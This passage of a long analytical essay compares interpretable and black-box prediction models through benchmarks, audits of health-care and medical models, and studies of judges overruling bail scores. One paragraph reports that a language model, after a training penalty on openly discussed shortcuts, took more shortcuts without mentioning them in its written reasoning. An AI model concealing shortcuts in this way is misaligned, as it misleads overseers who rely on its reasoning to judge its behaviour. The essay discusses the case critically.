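Noise in the outcomes makes large Rashomon sets more likely. Two patients with identical records may fare differently because one catches an infection. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10 per cent of patients and a simple one about 15 per cent. If chance then reverses a fifth of all outcomes, the complex model's error rate rises to 26 per cent (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) and the simple model's to 29 per cent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so if ε is four points, the simple model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

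Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise also changes what model builders do:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case.
2. A model's score on its training data therefore becomes a worse guide to its score on new data.
3. Builders notice the difference in testing and switch to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower decision tree.
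4. Among these simpler models, a larger fraction perform nearly as well as the best one, so an even simpler model may do.

Semenova and colleagues found the pattern described in the fourth step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also cite estimates that 8 to 38.5 per cent of labels in real datasets are noisy.

The source of the noise matters when people interpret a small gap. If the reversed outcomes in the example above were clerical errors instead of real chance events, the complex model would still be correct for five more patients in every hundred, but the benchmark would show a gap of only three.

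The argument that simple models can match complex ones is weakest when outcomes contain little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving. Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate image and language tasks. The argument fails if the outcome depends on combinations of inputs that no simple model can express. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it may be computationally very hard.

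*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that replacing a finished black box with a simpler copy generally reduces accuracy, but fitting a simple model directly to noisy outcomes need not do so.

A large Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from reading one model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models with nearly identical accuracy led to opposite accounts of whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a doctor who reads an accurate rule should remember that other rules with different weights might predict the disease equally well.

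### How the strongest interpretable methods work

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because he counted only linear formulas and the decision trees of the 1980s as simple. Newer interpretable methods are more flexible. Generalised additive models, for example, replace the straight line for each input with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input, xⱼ, raises or lowers the prediction, and β₀ is the starting point. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale where the effects add up. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

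Suppose β₀ is −3, a risk of 5 per cent. For one patient, the age curve adds 1.0, the curve for breathing rate adds 0.8 and the curve for blood urea subtracts 0.2. The total is −1.4, a risk of 20 per cent. A doctor can read each contribution off a graph and see that age contributed most.

This formula can't represent interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, as when a drug is dangerous only for people with weak kidneys. Builders can add pair terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as coloured grids. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so the model stays readable only if it includes just a few of them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that additive models are also harder to interpret when there are more than two classes to predict.

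An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its curves from thousands of tiny decision trees. Every curve starts flat. The software fits a small tree to the current errors using only one input, such as age, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, then repeats the cycle many times. The trees for age add up to a stepped curve. The software can then look for the pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining errors most. The finished model is a set of graphs whose values people can add up, even though nobody could follow the whole training process.

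Sparse decision trees have also improved. Breiman's 1984 method, CART, finds the best split for all the cases, then the best split for each subgroup, and never revises an earlier split, so it can miss combinations of variables. Suppose a machine fails only when exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Neither valve predicts failure by itself, so CART has no basis for splitting on either one first. But a tree that splits on both valves would predict every failure.

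Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole. They minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is an end point of the tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. There are far too many trees to check one by one, but the software can prove that whole groups of them cannot beat the best tree found so far, and skip them. Rudin says it can now find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

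### Scores on tables of data

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, fitted an additive model without pair terms to eight classification datasets, including ones on breast cancer, spam and wine. They compared it with a linear model and four kinds of black box.

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
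| Linear model | 0.883 |

Given 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black boxes would rank about 17 more correctly than the additive model. Replacing straight lines with curves closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, so adding terms for pairs of features might close some of it. But the black boxes' score is an average over four methods, and picking the best one for each dataset would probably give a higher score.

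The strongest black-box models for tabular data are now tabular foundation models. Developers train a large neural network on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user then supplies past cases with known outcomes, and the network predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested one of these networks, TabICLv2, on four collections of datasets. They also tested CatBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The table shows the average percentage of cases that each method classified correctly.

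| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Explainable boosting machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.0 |

Across 386 tests, the explainable boosting machine was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than CatBoost and 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2. The second gap is 35 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases, which would be serious if the cases were patients with suspected cancer. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases from each dataset, so the gaps may differ with more data.

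The explainable boosting machine fell further behind when the target was a number instead of a class. On 119 such datasets, its typical error was 0.60 times the standard deviation of the target, compared with 0.48 for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.70 for a linear model.

Supporters of explainable boosting machines often describe them as competitive with black boxes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for example, compares them with random forests and XGBoost, another method that adds up decision trees. Those methods were a reasonable standard until foundation models overtook them. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a newer version predicts better than any rival for a given amount of computing time on the 51 datasets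 of the TabArena benchmark.

Average scores hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared methods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| High or low income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
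| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

Logistic regression almost matched XGBoost on credit risk but was nearly useless for recognizing gestures. This fits Rudin's theory, because whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, whereas a gesture has already happened when the sensors record it. An additive model might have done better than logistic regression on the last two datasets, but Elhadri and colleagues did not test one.

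The accuracy given up also depends on which interpretable method is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not compare them with black boxes. For numerical targets, the best methods were explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A team that tries only one interpretable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it has to give up. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

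Billa and colleagues also summarise a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues, which they say provides strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Explainable boosting machines were among the additive models that best combined the two. The results for TabICLv2 suggest that this conclusion does not extend to the newest foundation models.

### Borrowing from black boxes

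A black box can help people build a better interpretable model. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) tried this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*. They used the records of 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over, 3.85 per cent of whom had a fall or a related injury within a year. They trained a version of a random forest to predict these events, and used Shapley values to identify which inputs, nonlinear effects and interactions influenced its predictions. They then added these to a Cox model, a standard formula for the risk of an event over time.

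The researchers scored the models by the C-index, which resembles the AUC but also accounts for when each person fell. The hints raised it very slightly, from 0.715 to 0.719, with a confidence interval for the improvement of 0.001 to 0.007. When the researchers started from all 409 available inputs, the hints raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722 and cut the number of parameters from 423 to 129. The hints therefore did more to shorten the model than to improve its predictions. They came from a post-hoc explanation that may have misrepresented the forest, but any such error did little harm because the researchers tested the resulting Cox model on separate patients.

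Other researchers keep a foundation model but make its last step readable. Eisenberg and colleagues' own method uses TabICLv2 to find past cases that resemble the new one, then fits a linear formula that applies only to that case. It was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average and beat the explainable boosting machine on all four collections. The formula shows how much each input added to the score, but not how the inputs affected which past cases TabICLv2 retrieved. Even an input with a weight of zero may have affected that choice.

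*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a method that predicts using a weighted average of past outcomes. A doctor could see which earlier patients affected a prediction and by how much, but not how the network computed their similarity to the new patient. On 55 datasets, the method did about as well as existing foundation models.

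*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a network that computes a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Its average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a matching network without this constraint, so being additive did not reduce its accuracy. The larger TabPFN v2 scored 0.872. However, nobody can follow how the additive network computes each contribution. None of these hybrids would pass Lipton's test, which requires that a person can work through every step.

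Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The benchmarks support the weaker rule, because the accuracy gap varies so much that a hospital or bank can't know how much accuracy it would give up until it has tested both kinds of model on its own data. The stronger rule would also require someone to decide how small a gap counts as equal.

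### Images, text and open-ended diagnosis

Additive models and sparse trees work best when each input means something by itself, which a single pixel does not. If a photograph of a dog shifts slightly to the left, most of the pixel values change, but it is still a photograph of a dog. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it. An additive model that treated "not" and "bad" as separate signs of a complaint would misclassify a review that called a restaurant "not bad".

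Rudin describes partly interpretable neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of their training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers had built them. A birdwatcher can check whether the matching parts look alike, although the network's measure of similarity remains opaque.

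Open-ended diagnosis doesn't start with a fixed list of inputs, because someone has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order. Microsoft published a study of this task in the journal *Science* in October 2026 and described it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

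The study compared a black box with doctors rather than with an interpretable model, so it does not measure how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. But a scorecard such as CURB-65 could not do the task at all. A hospital that refused to use black boxes would have to rely on its doctors, who would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses per hundred hard cases. If real patients benefited even half as much, the loss would be far larger than the typical gap between black boxes and interpretable models on tabular data. The hospital would then need a much stronger reason to refuse a black box than it would for scoring pneumonia.

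Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but this does not necessarily make them interpretable, because the reasons are output from the same network and need not describe the computation that led to the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

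That example came from a mistake in training, so it does not show how often written reasons mislead people in normal use. Reasons can still help a doctor who checks them against other evidence. If a system writes that a patient's potassium is low, the doctor can check the blood test, but the test will not show whether the potassium result influenced the system's diagnosis.

### Whether the target was right

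These comparisons all treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer. COMPAS and Rudin's three rules are about equally good at predicting arrests, but courts may care more about whether someone will commit a crime. A burglar whom the police never catch is recorded as not having reoffended, so both models count as correct if they rate him low risk. If an elderly woman falls at home and tells nobody, her health records won't show the fall, and the falls model will score better if it predicted that she wouldn't fall.

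A different score, such as net benefit, does not solve this problem, because it still relies on the recorded outcomes. A larger benchmark does not help either if its new cases have the same fault.

Benchmarks also can't show that an important outcome has been left out. Suppose a black box and an additive model predict which patients will get their HbA1c below 7 per cent on a new drug. Neither model's score would change if every patient who reached that level felt worse than before.

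## Audits: faults found in what models had learned

A benchmark scores a model against the target its builders chose. Auditors search for faults that this score cannot show. Some read the model's rule or examine the numbers inside a network, while others compare the model's output with outcomes its objective left out.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which would be cheaper and safer than admitting them. Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what the project found and decided.

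Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients.

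The fault was a hidden treatment effect. Hospital care had kept people with asthma alive, but without it they are much more likely than others to die of pneumonia. A hospital that used the models to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without that care.

The error improved the model's scores on unseen patients, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. Suppose 5 of 100 patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20 would have died at home. The penalty that logistic regression minimises totals 19.9 for a model that puts each patient's risk at 5 per cent, and 29.2 for one that puts it at 20 per cent. The second model scores worse, although it is the better guide to who needs a hospital bed.

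The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried more about patterns they had not seen. The networks were more accurate than the rules, so they might have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule expressed. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The researchers set the networks aside and used only readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

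This caution had a drawback that nobody measured, since a less accurate model may send home some people whom the network would have admitted. The researchers weighed that known loss against possible faults in the network that they had not identified.

Caruana and colleagues later showed that the choice need not be so stark. They used additive models, which add up one readable curve for each input. They fitted the models to the records of 9,847 of the project's patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11 per cent of the patients had died.

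| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pair terms | 0.858 |

On these records, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the last model came close to matching them. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Doctors could remove the graph, or redraw it by hand so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the model's predictions overall. But doctors would have to use evidence from outside these records to estimate how high the redrawn graph should be, because few of the patients with asthma went without intensive care.

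Editing the graph also differs from deleting the input and refitting the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that refitting would change the model's other graphs, because the inputs are correlated. The refitted model could, for example, assign part of asthma's false protective effect to wheezing.

The additive model also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, but had not yet confirmed it. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (AAAS, 2017), the team believed that the old neural network had learned the same pattern for chest pain. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based method, which had revealed some of what the network had learned, had produced no rule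 about chest pain.

This is good evidence that readable models can expose hidden treatment effects. However, Caruana had worked on the original project, so the second discovery of the asthma pattern was not a blind test. The team also did not test whether an edited model led to better decisions about admission.

Larger models are harder to read. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second additive model that used 3,956 inputs to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but it had too many graphs to read one by one. For each of three patients, the researchers looked instead at the six terms that added most to the risk. A false protective effect like that of asthma would not appear on these lists, because it lowers the risk.

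In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under usual care.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used algorithm.

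Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. They compared each patient's score, calculated from one year's insurance claims, with the patient's health in the following year.

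At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the total cost of a patient's care, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in reaching a clinic, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. A sick person who cannot get to a clinic costs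 an insurer little, so the algorithm gives that person a low score.

The fault was that the algorithm's objective contained only cost, a proxy for health, and omitted health itself, which mattered to the programme. An auditor who checked how accurately the algorithm predicted cost for each group would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing scores with health records, so they did not need to read the rule. Reading it might even have reassured them, because it used diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Knowing the target then helped them explain the gap. They also had access that outsiders rarely get, because companies usually keep their algorithms and training data secret.

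The case supports Krishnan's argument that people can detect discrimination by comparing a model's results across groups. But the comparison worked only because the researchers also had a measure of health. Comparing the scores with costs, the outcome the developer had chosen, would not have been enough to detect the discrimination.

To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way but gave each a different target. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing.

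| Target | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs that the top 3% incurred |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The second model nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. It predicted cost less accurately than the first, so anyone choosing between them on that measure would have picked the model with the larger racial gap. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predictions of cost alone reduced the bias by 84 per cent, but the size of any reduction depends on how researchers measure bias.

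Obermeyer and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, a much larger figure than the retrained models gave. But the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which no real model would know in advance, so the results for the retrained models are a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

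Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to close the gap. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for how ill a patient is. Doctors can record only the conditions they diagnose, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so their records may understate how ill they were. Health systems also assume that extra nursing would help the sickest patients most. The audit did not test this assumption, and it may be false.

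### What an Alzheimer's blood test relied on

Pleiades is a neural network with 7 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to read. The company Prima Mente trained it on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that affect which genes are active. The company's researchers used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. They trained the detection step on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

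Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports what the network relied on. Goodfire, which develops methods for examining neural networks, worked with Prima Mente on the study. The researchers first trained small models, called probes, to recover known facts about a DNA fragment from the numbers inside Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's length and methylation, but less about where in the genome it came from.

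A probe can show that a network contains information but not whether the network uses it. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates those internal numbers into distinct features, and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the network's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length.

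To check the finding, they built logistic regression models that used only measurements a person could name. For fragment length, they started with 2,478 candidate measurements and kept the 11 that predicted the disease most consistently when they resampled the training data. They then tested the models on 25 people from a separate study.

| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
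| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length could be an excellent sign of Alzheimer's or barely better than guessing. The check is also indirect because it relies on a separate model. It suggests that fragment length can predict the disease, but it doesn't prove that Pleiades uses length in the same way. A more direct test would be to change the lengths in the data and see whether Pleiades's diagnoses changed.

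Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data instead of the disease, but nobody has shown that relying on it is a fault. Suppose one clinic stored blood from Alzheimer's patients longer than blood from healthy volunteers, and the DNA broke up in storage. The network would then be detecting old samples. Storage time would be missing from the network's inputs, but a laboratory technician who heard that the network relied on length might spot the problem at once.

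The result from the separate study makes the storage explanation less likely, because the same accident would have had to happen in both studies. The researchers also tested their final model on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51. They take this as a sign that the model detects Alzheimer's specifically, rather than brain disease in general. But a model that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples might also fail on Parkinson's samples, so this test does not rule out the storage explanation.

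The biotechnology news outlet GEN reported that Pleiades had "demonstrated" a new class of biomarkers, but Goodfire calls its work an early proof of concept and says that studies of larger groups are under way. So far, the audit has given biologists a hypothesis to test, which the network's AUC could not have provided.

### When a rising AUC means more deaths

In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital relies on a survival model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, who are the ones it helps. Invented figures for 100 patients with each kind of tumour show how much withholding treatment in this way can raise the model's AUC.

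| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Share of survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Share of deaths among fast-growing tumours | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The model appears to have improved even though twenty more people die.

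A model that helps patients can appear to get worse because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10 per cent risk, none of whom take statins. Doctors give statins to the first group, and its risk falls to 20 per cent. Ten people avoid a heart attack, but the two groups' risks are now closer together, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore withdraw a model that was helping patients.

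Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when these reversals occur in a simple setting. They assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment then changes for only one group, which in the radiotherapy example is the one with the worse prognosis. The AUC can therefore rise only if that group's survival has fallen. This holds however accurate the model was on past records. In simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without any extreme treatment effects.

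Few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, so the proof is more useful as a warning than as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it only to review models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper evaluation.

Checking calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed rates, would have shown a problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 per cent did. But the model in the statin example would also have been poorly calibrated, even though it helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect.

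The fault in the radiotherapy model is a hidden treatment effect, as in the pneumonia models, but a doctor reading the rule would be less likely to notice it. The rule that patients with faster-growing tumours die sooner is true and unsurprising. To see the problem, the doctor would have to remember that radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours and realise how the hospital planned to use the predictions.

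Monitoring would also have worked differently in the two cases. If a hospital had sent home pneumonia patients with asthma, more of the patients the model ranked as low-risk would have died. The AUC would have fallen, warning the hospital, but only after the deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that guidance from American and European medical regulators relies too much on monitoring predictive performance. Comparing patients' health before and after a model's introduction is better, but other changes in care may distort the comparison. They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen carers and compares their patients' health with that of the other carers' patients.

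### The faults nobody publishes

An audit can prove that a model has a fault, but published audits cannot show how common such faults are. Researchers are more likely to write up an audit that finds a fault, and nobody knows how many audits have found none or how many faulty models have never been examined. Most companies do not give outsiders the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

Published cases may also make black boxes look safer than interpretable models. In the pneumonia project, researchers saw the asthma pattern in the rules and in logistic regression, but only inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. A count of observed faults would make the networks look safest because nobody could inspect what they had learned.

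People who read a model are also more likely to notice a fault if it contradicts what they already believe. Doctors questioned the asthma pattern because they knew that asthma is dangerous. They may miss a false pattern that fits their expectations. The pneumonia model's graph for age, for example, has a small jump in risk at about 86. Caruana and colleagues thought it might be a quirk of the model, but they also considered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, which could raise their risk of death. Most readers would expect risk to rise with age, so they might not question the jump. If doctors used the model to decide that very old patients were unlikely to benefit from intensive care, they could make its prediction come true.

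To better estimate how common faults are, auditors would need to take a random sample of models in use, decide in advance which groups and outcomes to compare, and publish every result, including audits that found nothing. They would still need to test whether repairs help patients. Caruana and colleagues showed how to edit a graph, and Obermeyer and colleagues showed how a new target would change the list of patients selected, but neither study measured whether these changes improved anyone's health.

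## Field records: what happens when people overrule a model

Doctors who know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would be right to overrule a model that treats asthma as protective, but people also overrule models that are correct. Records from courts, employers and a child-welfare hotline give some idea of how often human judgement improves on a model's advice.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overruling a formula. The formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. An observer who knows this should ignore the formula and predict that the professor will stay at home.

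A broken leg justifies the override because it is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. The formula doesn't account for it, and broken legs are so rare that its builders would have had too few cases to learn their effect even if they had recorded them.

Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found an exception like the broken leg. Suppose the formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. An observer who overrules it for five people with broken legs will be right about all five, raising the number of correct predictions to 905. Suppose the observer also overrules it for 50 people who look tired, which may seem as good a reason as a broken leg. If 40 of them go anyway, the number falls to 875.

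Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which mentions 136 studies comparing experts' judgement with statistical prediction. Experts did better in no more than 5 per cent of them. These studies compared experts with formulas, so they do not show how well experts do when they can see a formula's prediction and choose when to overrule it.

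### What court records leave out

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant who goes home may miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Researchers call either outcome misconduct. A model can estimate the risk of misconduct from facts such as age and previous convictions.

A judge may disagree with the model because they know something it doesn't include, such as a threat the defendant made that morning, and those overrides should reduce misconduct. A judge may also accept more misconduct in order to improve an outcome the model leaves out. If the judge has misjudged the risk, misconduct will rise and no other outcome will improve.

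Researchers who measure only misconduct cannot tell the last two apart. Suppose a judge releases a single father with a 30 per cent risk of misconduct, because nobody else can look after his children, and detains another man with a 25 per cent risk. The judge has released the riskier man, but may have estimated both risks correctly and thought that the children mattered more than the difference. Calling the decision a mistake because of the misconduct risk alone would be omitted-payoff bias.

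A second difficulty is that nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges detained would have missed court or committed new crimes if released. This is called the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or label, is available only for the defendants whom judges released. It matters because judges may have had good reasons for their choices. If they detained the defendants who seemed most aggressive in court, the released defendants would be safer than their records suggest, and a model trained on them would underestimate the danger of releasing the rest.

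Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed both difficulties in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They handled selective labels by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because the courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk. If the remaining 80 commit less misconduct than the strict judge's 80, the model is better than the strict judge at choosing which ten additional defendants to detain.

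Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a black box that combined many decision trees, did better than the judges in a simulation. It could reduce crime (which in this study includes missing a court date) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between strict and lenient judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges detained and has to estimate how they would have behaved.

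The researchers tested for omitted payoffs by checking whether the model did worse on other outcomes that judges might care about. It reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time, so concern about violence or racial fairness does not explain why the judges did worse. But the judges never saw this model, so the study could not measure how well they would have used its advice.

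### Judges who could read the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who did receive a model's advice. The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The model was a points score like CURB-65. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest.

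The judges received a report on each defendant that listed every risk factor the model used, and they had learned how the scoring worked. The report also contained facts that were not part of the score, such as homelessness, details of the charge and warnings from the officer who prepared it. Judges overruled the model in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended for release, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended for detention.

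Some judges may overrule a model only because they want to release more people than its designers did. To separate this preference from errors in judging risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at the judge's release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

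Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so this comparison also had the selective-labels problem. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each cut-off on the risk score.

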